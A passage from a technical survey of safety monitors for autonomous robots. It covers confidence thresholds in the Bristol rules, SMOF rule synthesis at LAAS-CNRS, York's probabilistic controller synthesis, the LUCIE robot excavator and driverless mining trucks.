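confidence needed to restrict movement = 1 − *s* × max(*r*ₕ, *r*ₘ, *r*_f)

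One example is the requirement that the robot move slowly when it carries an object and a person is present. A direct risk to one person has a weight of 0.5 and medium severity counts as 1.5, so the product is 0.75. A rule that allows normal speed would therefore need a confidence of 0.75, while a rule that slows the robot needs only 0.25. As the danger rises, the robot needs more evidence to go ahead and less to hold back. This makes sense because slowing down for a person who isn't there wastes only a little time.

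The group chose the numerical weights by looking at the hazards in its own checklist and analysis, and gave worse outcomes larger values. This justifies the order of the weights but not their size. If medium severity counted as 1.2, the threshold for allowing movement would fall to 0.6. If it counted as 2, the threshold would reach 1.0, and the method would reject the hazard and require a redesign.

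The weight of 0.5 also depends on the other rules working. The authors count only one person at risk because they expect a collision to trigger rules that stop the robot before it reaches anyone else. If those rules failed, the weight would be too low. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025) write that the standard procedures are often insufficient for robots that work with people, and propose a more objective analysis that does not rely on experts alone.

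The other side of the comparison, the confidence that the robot calculates from its sensors, has a more basic problem. Woodman and colleagues describe a value of 0.9 as being 90 per cent sure. Their formula is:

confidence = 2*r* − σ/*n*

Here *r* is the confidence that the rule requires, *n* is the number of samples and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they spread. If all the samples agree, the result is 2*r*. When *r* is 0.7, this gives 1.4, which cannot be a probability.

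The result also depends on the unit of measurement. If a distance sensor returns 900, 900, 900 and 910 millimetres, the standard deviation is 5 and the confidence is 1.4 − 5/4 = 0.15, so the robot treats the reading as unreliable. The same readings in metres have a standard deviation of 0.005 and a confidence of almost 1.4. If someone tunes the formula for each sensor, it can flag readings that suddenly scatter, but a threshold of 0.75 does not mean a 75 per cent chance that the reading is right.

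### What happens when a sensor fails

The group's safety rule stops the forward motor if an obstacle is closer than 200 millimetres or if the sensor confidence falls below 0.7. In tests with a simulated distance sensor, two false readings pushed the confidence below that threshold. When the sensor failed completely, the software set the confidence to −999, a code for a broken sensor.

The printed rule does something else:

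IF the obstacle is closer than 200 mm  
AND confidence is at least 0.7  
THEN stop the forward motor

This rule stops the robot only if the obstacle is close and the sensor is reliable. If the sensor fails, the confidence condition is false, and the rule lets the robot keep driving without reliable sensing. The printed rule could not have produced the behaviour the authors report, so their software presumably used a different version. The mistake is easy to make in this format because "close or uncertain" needs an OR and the format only has AND.

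Turning the rule round fixes it:

IF the obstacle is at least 200 mm away  
AND confidence is at least 0.7  
THEN allow forward movement, ELSE stop it

The robot now moves only while the sensors show that the way is clear. A close obstacle, a scattered reading or a dead sensor makes a condition fail, which stops the robot. The designer doesn't have to predict every way a sensor can break, as long as the fault shows up in the confidence value.

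The rule for carrying an object near a person has the same weakness as the printed obstacle rule, despite its low threshold. It slows the robot when a person detector reports someone with a confidence of at least 0.25. If the detector stops working and returns −999, the robot keeps its normal speed. A lower threshold lets the rule respond to less certain detections, but it doesn't help when the detector gives no valid reading.

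Under the rule "move only if shown safe", every brief sensor fault interrupts the robot's work. Woodman and colleagues accept this and say that their system puts safety before availability. The choice is sensible for a wheeled robot at low speed, since an unnecessary stop rarely hurts anyone. These sensor tests took place only in simulation. Woodman's later thesis, *Novel approaches for the safety of human-robot interaction*, also reports experiments on physical hardware.

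### The cost of waiting for evidence

The robot may be moving while it collects samples. At walking pace, the average delay of 218 milliseconds in the simulation means it travels about 0.3 metres before it starts to brake. The stopping time in the separation rule therefore has to include this delay. The worst case may be longer than the average. The delay was reportedly under half a second on the authors' computer, which could mean up to 0.7 metres at walking pace.

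Most of the delay, about 176 of the 218 milliseconds, came from collecting the four samples that the person rule needs to reach the required confidence. The number of samples rises in proportion to that confidence. If four samples are enough for the person rule's threshold of 0.25, a threshold of 0.75 would take 12 samples and more than half a second. A designer who raises the threshold to make a rule safer may therefore end up with a robot that reacts too late. Faster detection or a lower speed would ease the problem.

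### Starting from unsafe commands

A late stop can injure someone even if no part of the robot is broken. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is designed to find such hazards. A team using STPA decides which losses it wants to prevent, then lists the commands that control the machine. For each command, the team asks whether harm could result if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon or too late.

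An example from the University of York applies these questions to a robot arm that takes components from a worker. If the arm doesn't grab a component, the production line may stall. If it grabs one while moving fast, it may come too close to the worker. In the second case, the gripper works perfectly, and the danger comes from carrying out a normal command at the wrong speed.

Brosque and Halder used STPA on a self-driving haul truck at a test site in California in *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment*. Both work for SafeAI, the company that develops the system. For the command "stop for obstacle", they considered a truck that doesn't stop, accelerates instead, stops too late or applies the wrong brake. They then looked for causes. The truck might fail to stop because its perception software didn't check for moving objects, or detected an object but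 didn't record its position. Each cause led to a more detailed requirement, such as identifying stationary equipment in the truck's path 40 to 80 metres away.

This traces a hazard further into the software than the Bristol method does, but it doesn't account for surroundings that nobody listed. SafeAI dealt with that by running the truck only inside a boundary, during the day shift, on loose gravel without ice or mud, and with nobody allowed in its path while it drove itself. These restrictions are close to the old solution of putting a fence around the robot, which is practical in a quarry but not in a home.

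### When rules contradict each other

The truck's requirements also show how easily careful people can write rules that conflict. One requires the truck to stay at least 20 metres from any obstacle. A more detailed one requires it to begin a normal stop when it is 20 metres away. A truck that starts braking at 20 metres will end up closer than that, so following the second requirement breaks the first.

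Other contradictions appear only in certain situations. The Bristol rule that stops all movement after a collision is right if the robot has bumped into a table, but wrong if it has pinned a person against the table. A reviewer who read the collision rule or the rule for tables alone would not spot an error.

The lack of an OR causes a further problem. Woodman and colleagues advise designers to write a second rule when they need an OR. This works for restrictions, because either rule can stop the robot, but it fails for permissions. Suppose a robot may move if either its camera or its laser scanner shows a clear path, and the designer writes one permission rule for each sensor. Because the most severe restriction always applies, the two rules together require both sensors to show a clear path. If the camera fails, the robot stops even when the laser scanner shows that the path is clear.

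The group's tool finds conflicts by comparing rules in pairs. With 22 rules there are 231 pairs, which a computer can check quickly, but some conflicts arise only among three rules. For example, one rule might record that a person is nearby, a second might use that record to block the wheels, and a third might allow them to move. There are 1,540 groups of three, and each may behave differently depending on the robot's mode and sensor readings. *SMOF*, a framework from Toulouse, instead generates the rules by computer from the results of a hazard analysis.

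## Computing safety rules that still let the robot work

Someone writing safety rules by hand has to guard against every route to an accident without stopping the robot more than necessary. SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework from LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse, automates much of this work. Engineers specify what must never happen and what the safety layer can do to prevent it, and a program searches for rules that prevent the accident while still letting the robot move.

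The method starts from a hazard analysis with guide words. Engineers select the hazards that the safety layer can prevent and restate each one as a safety invariant about quantities the layer can measure. For example, "the robot must not go too fast" becomes *v* < *v*_max, where *v* is the measured speed and *v*_max is the limit. They model each invariant separately to keep each model small enough for a person to check.

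### Where the safety margin begins

SMOF divides each measured quantity into ranges. Speed, for example, has a safe range well below the limit, a warning range just below it, and a catastrophic range from the limit upwards. The model represents these ranges as 0, 1 and 2 and contains no exact speeds. A warning state is one from which the system could reach a catastrophic state in a single step. In the model, the system cannot leave a catastrophic state.

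A real robot must pass through the speeds in between to get from a safe speed to an excessive one. Engineers express this with a continuity constraint, under which the speed value can stay the same or change by one at each step. The robot therefore always enters the warning range before it breaks the limit.

The width of the warning range depends on the machine. As an invented example, suppose the limit is 1.4 metres per second, the robot can accelerate by at most 1 m/s², and 0.1 seconds pass between crossing the threshold and the brakes taking hold. In that time the speed can rise by:

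1 m/s² × 0.1 s = 0.1 m/s

Braking must therefore start at 1.3 metres per second. With the Bristol group's average delay of 218 milliseconds, it would have to start at about 1.18 metres per second, so a slower safety layer reduces the robot's usable speed. Masson calls for setting the margin through a worst-case analysis that covers the machine's dynamics and the time it takes to detect the crossing and react.

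### What the safety layer can do

Engineers describe each intervention by its preconditions and its effect, which rules out some of the states that could otherwise come next. Braking, for example, prevents the speed from moving into a higher range at the next step.

A static precondition concerns the present state. For example, the safety layer can stop an arm from extending only if the arm is still folded. A sequential precondition concerns the state immediately before the present one. Braking prevents overspeed only if it starts when the robot has just entered the warning range. If the robot has been in that range for a while, it may already be travelling at 1.39 metres per second, and braking would come too late.

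For the speed limit, the engineer fills in three lines of a template, giving the ranges of the speed, the catastrophic value, and the brake with its precondition and effect. The program returns one strategy (SMOF's term for the complete set of rules protecting an invariant), which is to brake whenever the speed is in the warning range. That rule is simple enough to write by hand, but the search becomes useful when several quantities and interventions affect each other.

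### Safety and permissiveness as formulas

SMOF states safety and permissiveness as two separate requirements in computation tree logic, a temporal logic that covers the different futures possible from a given state. The safety requirement is:

AG ¬cata

Here "cata" means that the system is in a catastrophic state, and ¬ means "not". G means "always", as in the Safe-ROS formula, and A means "on every possible future path". The formula requires that the system never enters a catastrophic state, whatever happens.

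The permissiveness requirement applies to every state *s* that is not catastrophic:

AG (EF *s*)

E means "on at least one path", and F again means "eventually". From every state the system can reach, there must be a path to *s*. Masson calls this universal permissiveness. Permanent braking does not meet this requirement, because no path leads from standstill back to a state where the robot is moving.

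Engineers can use a weaker requirement called simple permissiveness, written EF *s*, which means only that the robot can reach *s* from its initial state. An emergency stop that only a person can release meets this requirement, because the robot could move before the stop.

Under both versions, a strategy passes if some route to each state exists, even a long one that the robot would rarely take. A robot could therefore satisfy the formula and still be too slow for its job.

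### How the program searches

The program builds a tree in which each level is a warning state and each branch assigns a combination of interventions to that state. Two interventions allow four combinations (neither, either one alone, or both), so a model with three warning states has 4³ = 64 candidate strategies. When NuSMV, an existing model checker, shows that a partly built strategy cannot succeed, the program abandons that branch and everything below it, a technique known as branch and bound.

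If the thorough version of the search finishes without finding a strategy, none exists for that model. Engineers can then stop looking for a cleverer rule, because they have to change something else.

The thorough search was too slow to be practical for a collision model of the airport runway robot, which had 94 warning states and two interventions, giving about 4 × 10⁵⁶ candidate strategies. A faster version finished in four minutes and found no valid strategy, but it can skip valid ones, so one may still exist.

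### The KUKA robot and its arm

The Toulouse group applied the method to a mobile manipulator from the German company KUKA, a wheeled platform with an arm that picks up and carries boxes in a factory it shares with workers. Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, report that 100 lines of the hazard analysis had some degree of severity, and that these led to 13 safety invariants. The safety layer could handle seven of them, and the hazards behind the other six needed different measures.

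Under one of the seven rules, the arm must not be extended while the platform moves fast. The model has only six states, one for each combination of three speed ranges and two arm positions, but the solution isn't obvious.

If the safety layer can only brake, it cannot stop the arm from extending while the robot is driving fast. It therefore has to brake as soon as the speed enters the warning range, even if the arm is folded. This is safe, but the platform can never drive fast, so universal permissiveness fails and SMOF returns no strategy.

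The group then added an intervention that blocks a folded arm from extending. With both interventions available, the program found a single strategy:

| | Low speed | Speed in the warning range | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded | No restriction | Block the arm | Block the arm |
| Arm extended | No restriction | Brake | Catastrophic; the rules keep the robot out |

The robot can now drive fast with its arm folded and use its arm at low speed. To allow this, the safety layer needs a dependable way to block the arm. Masson points out that a new intervention can mean adding an actuator, making an existing one more reliable, or writing new software to a high standard.

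### When no strategy exists

The same robot had a harder problem with its gripper. Its boxes had open tops, so one invariant was that the robot must not tilt a gripped box beyond a certain angle. The safety layer could stop the arm from rotating but had no control over the gripper. The robot could tilt its empty gripper first and then grab a box, and no set of rules could prevent this.

The engineers first weakened the invariant so that it applied only outside the storage area. KUKA had told them that parts falling there were not very dangerous because they would not fall far. The engineers later found that a second intervention, locking the gripper so that it could not close, solved the original problem without compromising safety.

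The group found such solutions by studying the models by hand, which Masson says is unrealistic for larger ones. Her thesis proposes three kinds of help, beginning with a diagnosis program. Given a strategy that is safe but too restrictive, the program lists the states the robot can no longer reach and the interventions responsible. For the KUKA arm with brakes only, it shows that no path leads from braking in the warning range to high speed with the arm folded. The engineer then has to decide whether the robot ever needs to drive that fast.

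The permissiveness requirement can be too strict. SMOF normally requires every non-catastrophic state to remain reachable, including speeds that the robot has no use for. Exempting all warning states from this requirement would not work, because some robots have to operate in them. The runway robot, for instance, must drive close to the lights it measures.

Masson therefore lets engineers name the functions that the robot needs. For the KUKA robot these were driving at cruising speed, driving slowly or stopping, extending the arm and folding it. The requirement for each function becomes:

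AG (EF *req*)

Here *req* is true in any state that serves the function, and the robot only has to be able to reach one such state. With these four requirements, the program also accepted the strategy that uses only the brakes. That strategy may be better, since it never restricts the arm and needs no blocking mechanism. It had failed before only because it ruled out high speeds that the robot did not need for its work.

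The list of functions has to be complete, however. If the robot must sometimes drive and use its arm at the same time, the engineer has to list that as a separate function. Otherwise, a strategy could keep each ability available separately but never allow both together.

If no strategy preserves every function, engineers can scale back one function at a time. They can require a lower speed, accept that an intervention may end the function until a person steps in, or give up the function entirely. The group first published this approach in *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* (2018), which reports that it helped them find more strategies and made it easier to weigh safety against availability.

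Masson's third proposal is a method for suggesting new interventions. It starts with an ideal intervention that blocks only the final step into a catastrophic state. For the KUKA arm, this would have to prevent the arm from being both fast and extended while allowing either one alone. Masson considers such precise control of both quantities together too complex to trust, so the method splits it into simpler interventions that each affect one quantity, such as stopping the speed from rising or the arm from extending. An engineer then removes any the machine cannot carry out and adds realistic delays.

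On the arm problem, the method produced the blocking intervention that the group had already worked out. On the gripper problem, Masson started with no interventions and obtained two strategies. One was the known solution. The other opened the gripper whenever a held box tilted into the warning range. This technically satisfies the invariant, because the robot is no longer gripping the box once it drops it.

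Masson worked through both examples by hand and did not build the suggestion tool. Because the answers were already known, the examples show that the method can recover a good intervention, but not that it would find one in a larger, unfamiliar problem.

### Combining the strategies

If the engineers had written a separate invariant against dropping boxes, opening the gripper would violate it. The final step of SMOF is to check for such conflicts. Engineers merge the models of all the invariants into one, and the model checker searches it for states in which two strategies would trigger incompatible interventions, such as braking and accelerating.

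Unlike the Bristol tool, this check examines all the strategies together, so it can find a conflict that arises only when three rules combine. But the engineers have to specify which interventions are incompatible, apart from obvious cases such as raising and lowering the same quantity. They also test permissiveness again, because one invariant's intervention can prevent the system from reaching states that another invariant's rules had allowed.

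### Solving the problem as a game

The Toulouse group also tried treating the problem as a game between the safety layer and an opponent. The opponent represents the robot and its surroundings, and can make any move the model allows. The safety layer wins if the opponent can never force a catastrophic state, and a winning strategy provides the safety rules.

*Model-checking and Game Theory for the Synthesis of Safety Rules* (2015) compares the two approaches. One program uses NuSMV with branch and bound, and the other uses UPPAAL-TIGA, a tool for solving games in which timing matters. Both are meant to produce rules that keep the system safe without unduly limiting what it can do. LAAS-CNRS cites performance as its reason for not adopting the game version. Other researchers continued to use games, notably for shielding, in which a safety layer corrects a controller's output as little as possible.

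Neither version uses probabilities. If the model allows a step into a catastrophic state, the rules must block that step, however unlikely it is. This gives a strong guarantee, but it leaves out useful interventions that usually but not always work.

Masson suggests combining such interventions with dependable ones, and describes an early attempt with researchers at KTH in Stockholm. Their safety function for an automated vehicle picks a path to a safe stopping place from a library computed in advance. If no path fits the situation, the vehicle slows down, which improves the chance of finding one, and makes an emergency stop if it still finds none. To compute such rules, SMOF would need a cost for each intervention and possibly a probability of success.

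### The York method: probabilities and a way back to work

Researchers at the University of York built a method based on probabilities and costs. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) applies it to a factory cell where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work on the same parts. The real cell, at a British company, had two sensors that triggered an emergency stop when someone came too close while the machines were active. The researchers wanted a safety layer that could choose among milder responses and then restart work in the cell.

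The model of the cell is a Markov decision process. In each state, a decision-maker chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. Each hazard starts out inactive, becomes active, and is then either mitigated or ends in a mishap. After mitigation, the safety layer plans how to resume work.

If the operator enters the safeguarded area, for example, the welder switches off and the robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance. Normal work resumes after the operator has left and acknowledged a notification. If the operator gets close to the active welding spot, the robot stops completely and can resume only after a reset procedure. SMOF can guarantee that the robot has a way to return to normal work, but the York method also computes the steps for doing so.

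The example assumes a 10 per cent chance that the operator enters the cell while knowing that the machines are active. The range finder then has a 5 per cent chance of failing to detect the person, and an undetected hazard has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a mishap. Multiplying the three gives the chance of a mishap by this route each time the situation arises:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, or one in a thousand

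If the range finder failed twice as often, the result would double. These figures only illustrate the method, so they do not measure the risk in the actual cell.

Each response also has scores for how much it disrupts production, how much it annoys the operator and how much effort it takes. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, searches for a policy that does best on the chosen measures. An engineer can ask for the highest productivity within a fixed level of risk, a trade-off that SMOF cannot express.

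The measure used to choose a policy affects safety. Gleirscher and Calinescu tested seven versions of the model, adding a hazard each time. Optimising for the safety layer's own performance most often produced policies with a 100 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. Policies chosen using rewards for productivity did worse, because those rewards competed with the rewards for reducing risk.

The 100 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers only what happens after the sensors have detected a hazard, and so excludes the 5 per cent of cases in which the range finder fails. It also depends on the safety layer acting before the operator does, which the paper justifies on the grounds that such controllers are usually much faster than people. All these results come from models, and the paper could give only a rough estimate of the processing time on a real controller.

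*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite, 2022) later applied the approach in a prototype manufacturing cell, using probabilistic model checking to compute a safety controller for a mobile robot that worked alongside a person.

### What a proof about the model leaves unproved

SMOF's guarantee holds for a model in which speed has three values. In the invented example, braking starts at 1.3 metres per second because the robot gains at most 0.1 before the brakes take effect. If the robot drives down a ramp and accelerates at 2 m/s² instead of 1, it gains 0.2 and reaches 1.5, exceeding the limit. The proof is still correct because the model includes neither the acceleration nor the threshold.

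SMOF handles time better than the Safe-ROS proof because its margin has to cover the delay. However, engineers must calculate that margin outside the proof and confirm it on the machine.

The proof also assumes that the brakes work as described and that the sensors report the right range. The second assumption is reasonable for the angle of an arm joint, but much less so when the invariant concerns the distance to a person and the measurement comes from the kind of learned perception software that Ferreira and colleagues survey.

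Errors can also enter after a strategy has been computed. The 2016 slides by Masson and colleagues show a strategy for the KUKA arm with the two interventions swapped. It brakes when the arm is folded and blocks the arm when it is extended, although in the model on the same slide, blocking works only on a folded arm. A robot programmed from this slide would be unsafe, because it could exceed the speed limit with its arm extended. The thesis gives the correct strategy, so the error probably came from preparing the slides, not from the method.

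Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to catch such errors. A program translates the computed policy into code for the robot, but the program is very hard to verify. They therefore also turn the policy into a simpler reference, a table of states that lists the correct response to each input, and use it to generate tests for the code.

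The set of tests is "complete", meaning that any code that behaves differently from the reference will fail at least one test. No finite set of tests could do this for arbitrary software, where an error might appear only after any number of steps. It is possible here because this kind of safety layer has few states, and because the engineers first check that the code has the same number of states and the same conditions as the reference. Passing every test then amounts to a proof that the code behaves like the reference.

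The testing software could itself have faults and pass bad code. The paper's check for this is to plant errors in the code and see whether the tests find them. The paper describes work in progress, with an example based on three hazards in the welding cell. It assumes that the model of the cell, including its probabilities, has already been validated. If the operator enters the cell more often than the model assumes, the risk will be higher than calculated even if the code passes every test.

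## The robot excavator LUCIE and later construction machines

The York researchers could model a factory cell because they knew its layout in advance. An excavator reshapes the ground as it digs, and its surroundings change whenever a lorry arrives or a worker walks past. One early attempt to design a safety layer for such a machine was for LUCIE, the Lancaster University Computerised Intelligent Excavator. The Lancaster team built LUCIE by adding sensors, computers and electrically controlled hydraulic valves to a JCB 801, a small tracked excavator.

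### Seventy rules for digging

LUCIE had to dig a flat-bottomed trench to a depth the user entered. Soil varies too much for a robot to repeat a fixed path, so the team made LUCIE react to resistance. *Controlling an Intelligent Excavator for Autonomous Digging in Difficult Ground* (Seward, Bradley and colleagues, 1992) describes how the software moves an imaginary target point through the soil and steers the bucket after it. The bucket lags further behind in harder ground, so the software can estimate the resistance from the gap, without a force sensor. When the gap reaches a set size, the software stops pushing the bucket down and starts dragging it towards the cab, because pushing down for too long could tip the machine over.

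LUCIE made these decisions using production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. Under one rule, the machine rotates the bucket and goes to empty it once the bucket is more than 300 millimetres into the ground. By 1996 the digging software needed about seventy rules, but only some of them applied in any one state, such as penetrating the soil or raising the bucket. The program went through the relevant rules in order, carried out the first action whose conditions held, and started again from the top. It took only one action per pass so that rules could not interact in unforeseen ways. With later safety work in mind, the team also allowed AND but not OR in the conditions, as the Bristol group did twenty years afterwards.

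The 1992 version already had a safety rule that stopped the machine if it tilted by 15 degrees or more. The program checked this rule before any digging rule, so it took priority. But the rule was part of the task controller, and a single processor ran everything. If the digging program had crashed, the tilt rule would have stopped working too. The sensor readings were also in shared memory that any part of the software could change, so a faulty digging rule could in principle have overwritten the tilt angle.

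LUCIE dug successfully in extensive field trials. It handled boulders and soils from very soft to very hard, and filled its bucket on most cycles. A cycle took about 25 seconds, roughly twice as long as a skilled operator needs, though the team judged the robot better than a novice. At this stage the computer controlled only the arm. Once the team decided to automate the tracks as well, they had to consider a heavy machine driving itself around a building site.

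### Six zones around the excavator

Zhang, Bradley and Seward (1993), in *Safety Critical Systems for Robot Excavation*, used HAZOP to identify the hazards of such a machine, both when it stands still to dig and when it moves across the site. In both cases the main hazard was a collision with people, vehicles, buildings, scaffolding or stored materials. The bucket could also throw its load far enough to hit someone beyond the arm's reach. A separate study covered software faults.

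The danger depends on distance, so the group divided the surroundings into six zones and suggested protection for each:

| Zone | Where it is | Danger | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close around the arm | The arm can kill someone or wreck a structure | Sensors on the arm |
| 2 | Within the arm's maximum reach | As in zone 1 | Ultrasonic sensors around the cab, with infrared for people |
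| 3 | Beyond reach, but within the emergency stopping distance | A moving excavator cannot stop in time | As in zone 2 |
| 4 | Beyond the stopping distance, but too close to steer around | The excavator can stop if it detects the obstacle promptly | As in zone 2 |
| 5 | Far enough away to steer around | Low, unless detection fails | Laser rangefinder on the roof |
| 6 | The edge of the working area | An intruder may enter | Movable fence or light beam |

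Zone 3 grows quickly with speed. If the machine travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and then slows at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a*

Suppose a machine reacts in half a second and slows at 1 m/s². It needs 1 metre to stop from 1 metre per second, and 3 metres from 2 metres per second. Doubling the speed therefore triples the minimum distance at which it must detect a person to stop in time.

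In Zone 1, the bucket has to hit the ground to dig, so a rule that stopped the arm on any contact would also prevent digging. Zhang and colleagues therefore required the robot to distinguish dangerous impacts from normal contact with uneven ground, which is much harder for a safety layer than checking a tilt angle.

One of the study's two basic principles was to keep people out of the working area during automatic operation. The team's later example specification dropped that rule for workers, who share the site with the machine, so the sensors for the inner zones have to provide most of the protection that a fence would have given them.

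### Hazards that depend on the ground

The team returned to the robot's hazards in *Safety analysis of autonomous excavator functionality* (Seward, Pace and colleagues, 2000), using a hazard analysis to set its safety requirements. The results influenced the specification of the safety manager. They also exposed problems with applying existing methods so early in a design and to a machine that works directly in unstructured surroundings.

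In *Safe and effective navigation of autonomous robots in hazardous environments*, Seward, Pace and Agate (2007) list three classes of hazard: hitting something on the surface, hitting something underground while digging, and toppling over. They analysed these with fault trees, which start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The two main branches of their toppling tree are the ground tilting beyond the normal limit, and the ground tilting beyond a smaller limit while the excavator is rocking, for instance because it has turned suddenly or is driving over rugged ground. A single threshold like the one in the 1992 software would miss the second case.

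Most branches of these fault trees ended in features of the surroundings that the robot had failed to perceive or allow for, whereas conventional fault trees mostly end in broken components. Poor traction, for example, can take the excavator off its expected path even though every part is working. The authors concluded that the robot must detect dangerous states, predict the consequences of an action before taking it, and be able to change its decision. That requires a lot of knowledge about the site, which is hard to fit into a small, easily checked safety layer.

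### How safe would be safe enough?

The team proposed a safety standard for the finished robot: it should cause no more accidents than a similar manually operated excavator. In 1994 Seward and colleagues expected the British safety regulator to take much the same view where a comparison was possible, though they thought the public might demand an improvement.

The standard is hard to test on a prototype. Suppose a manned excavator has one serious accident in every 100,000 hours of work, again an invented figure. If accidents occur independently at a constant rate, a robot would have to work for about 300,000 hours without a serious accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. One machine working 2,000 hours a year would need 150 years, so the safety argument for a machine like LUCIE has to rest mainly on its design and on tests of particular hazards.

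The same specification required the robot to be available for at least 75 per cent of a 24-hour day, or 18 hours. A safety manager that stopped the machine at every doubtful reading might meet the accident requirement but not the availability requirement.

### A separate computer with the power to refuse

In the 1996 design, Seward and colleagues gave the safety manager its own processor. A second processor handled digging and navigation, and a third controlled the arm and tracks. Any behaviour that could affect safety, such as swinging the cab round to empty the bucket, needed the safety manager's permission.

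This was a clear improvement on the tilt rule of 1992, because a crash in the digging program would no longer crash the safety software too. But the separation was incomplete, since the three processors shared one data line, a CAN bus of the kind used in cars. This left less wiring that could fail, but the designers recognised that a fault on the bus itself would now be critical, so they made the machine shut down if it detected one.

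The specification also lists a single tilt sensor for both safety and levelling the trench, which leaves the machine open to a common-cause failure. In its conclusions, the team recommends using self-checking sensors, and as few as possible. Using fewer sensors reduces the number of parts that can fail, but also the chance of catching one sensor's error by comparing it with another.

### What the laser scanner could miss

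The team chose a commercial laser scanner, the Leuze RotoScan, to detect obstacles. Its two beams each sweep a quarter circle, together covering a half circle ten times a second. It can detect objects more than 7 centimetres wide at up to 25 metres.

The scanner covers only a thin horizontal plane. It misses anything below the beam, such as a person lying on the ground if the scanner is high enough, and anything above it, such as an overhanging branch. It also misses trenches and holes, because the beam passes over them. In each direction it reports only the nearest object, so when the excavator's boom crosses the beam, the scanner misses anything behind the boom. The 1996 plan was to mount the scanner on top of the cab at the front, where the boom would seldom block it and where it could scan the space into which the cab was turning.

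Bump sensors at the machine's edges were to cover some of what the scanner missed, but they react only on contact. The example specification lets the cab turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. If the arm reached out 4 metres, the bucket would move at:

1.5 × 4 = 6 metres per second

At that speed, a bump sensor would respond only after the bucket had struck someone. Even with the scanner, the bucket would travel 60 centimetres between sweeps.

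*Data Interpretation from Leuze Rotoscan Sensor for Robot Localisation and Environment Mapping* (Seward, Quayle and colleagues, 2002) describes a later arrangement, with the scanner about half a metre above the ground. The team planned to add a second scanner on the opposite corner of the vehicle, which would raise the coverage to about 300 degrees and remove the blind spots behind the arm. Other sensors would have to protect the area directly behind the excavator.

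They also tested the scanner outdoors, both standing still and on a platform they pushed over slightly rough ground at about half a metre per second. Its average readings were right for most surfaces when it stood still, though they scattered more with distance. The errors were much larger when it moved, but shrank as the platform slowed down. Glass and rain were barely detectable and mostly produced false readings.

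The group concluded that the scanner was good enough for rough distances but could not measure accurately at close range while moving. A safety layer can use rough distances if it keeps a wide margin, but the machine will then stop more often. False readings are harder to handle, because filtering them out means waiting for more scans. The scanner also has a simpler mode, in which the user programs two boundaries around it and an object that crosses either one switches a relay. A designer could use this relay to stop the machine without relying on a program to interpret the scan.

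### How much of the safety manager existed

The digging system worked in the field, but there is much less evidence that the safety manager did. The 1996 paper describes the safety manager's role and presents much of the sensing as a plan. *Development of a safety manager for an autonomous mobile robot* (Pace and Seward, 1998) is devoted to the module. By 2002 the excavator had three onboard computers, one of them for the safety manager. The outdoor tests from that year covered only the scanner.

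The team was also moving safety into the rest of the control system. In *An Approach to Safety for a Robotic Excavator*, Pace and Seward (2000) proposed handling it at several levels of control. The 2007 paper lists only two onboard computers, and neither is a safety manager. In that design, the module that plans the robot's actions weighs safety against progress on the task. The group tested this planner in simulation, where an excavator had to avoid toppling into a trench.

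The papers from 1996, 2002 and 2007 report no trial in which the safety manager stopped the real excavator from doing something dangerous. LUCIE is a useful example of how to design a safety layer for a large mobile machine, but it provides almost no evidence of how well one works.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University were working on the same problem for a faster excavator. *Obstacle detection and safeguarding for a high-speed autonomous hydraulic excavator* (Leger, Rowe and Bares, 1998) describes two levels of protection. One detected obstacles so that the machine could avoid them, and the other detected motion and halted work when an unexpected person or vehicle approached. The researchers wanted to protect people without slowing production, a concern that became even more important for commercial machines.

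### Haul trucks that work in regular service

Self-driving mining trucks reached regular use before autonomous excavators like LUCIE did. Caterpillar demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1996, but Seward and colleagues wrote in 2007 that doubts about safety and cost had kept it off the market. Ishimoto and Hamada (2020), in *Safety Concept and Architecture for Autonomous Haulage System in Mining*, date the first operational use of such systems to around 2008 and say they have spread mainly in the iron ore mines of Western Australia. Mines have an advantage over building sites because one company controls the roads and who may use them.

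Ishimoto and Hamada work for Hitachi Construction Machinery, and their paper describes the protection around its driverless trucks in four layers:

| Layer | Responsible | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules and training | Mine operator | Limits on who may enter truck routes; procedures for starting and stopping trucks |
| 2. Barriers and signs | Mine operator | Barriers around the autonomous area, with gates |
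| 3. Control functions | Manufacturer | Obstacle detection; stopping when off route; travel permits |
| 4. Safety functions | Manufacturer | Remote stop; speed limit near manned vehicles; control system shut off outside autonomous operation |

The permits in the third layer work much like railway signals. A central traffic system divides each route into sections and reserves each section for one truck at a time. A truck that receives no permit for the next section stops before the end of its current one. It therefore also stops if the radio link fails.

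The fourth layer corresponds to the safety layer in other robots. Its functions are simple and must work even if everything in the third layer has failed. The system has too many components to analyse each one, so the engineers chose these functions by applying HAZOP guide words to the truck's actions: accelerating, slowing down, steering, stopping and raising its body. They then rated how much harm each deviation could cause, how often people would be exposed to it and whether they could avoid it. These ratings determined how reliable the matching safety function had to be.

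Obstacle detection is in the third layer, not the fourth. While a truck is driving itself, the safety functions are the remote stop, which someone has to trigger, and the speed limit, which applies when a manned vehicle is close. If a person on foot walks in front of the truck and nobody triggers the remote stop, the obstacle sensor, the barriers and the site rules provide the protection. This arrangement keeps complicated sensing out of the part that needs the highest reliability, but that part cannot detect a pedestrian by itself. Ishimoto and Hamada acknowledge that the manufacturer's measures alone cannot ensure safety, and that both of the manufacturer's layers depend on the mine's rules and barriers working.

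ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous mining and earth-moving machines, sets no common reliability target for these functions because the risks differ from one mine to another. It leaves the target to a risk assessment for each system.

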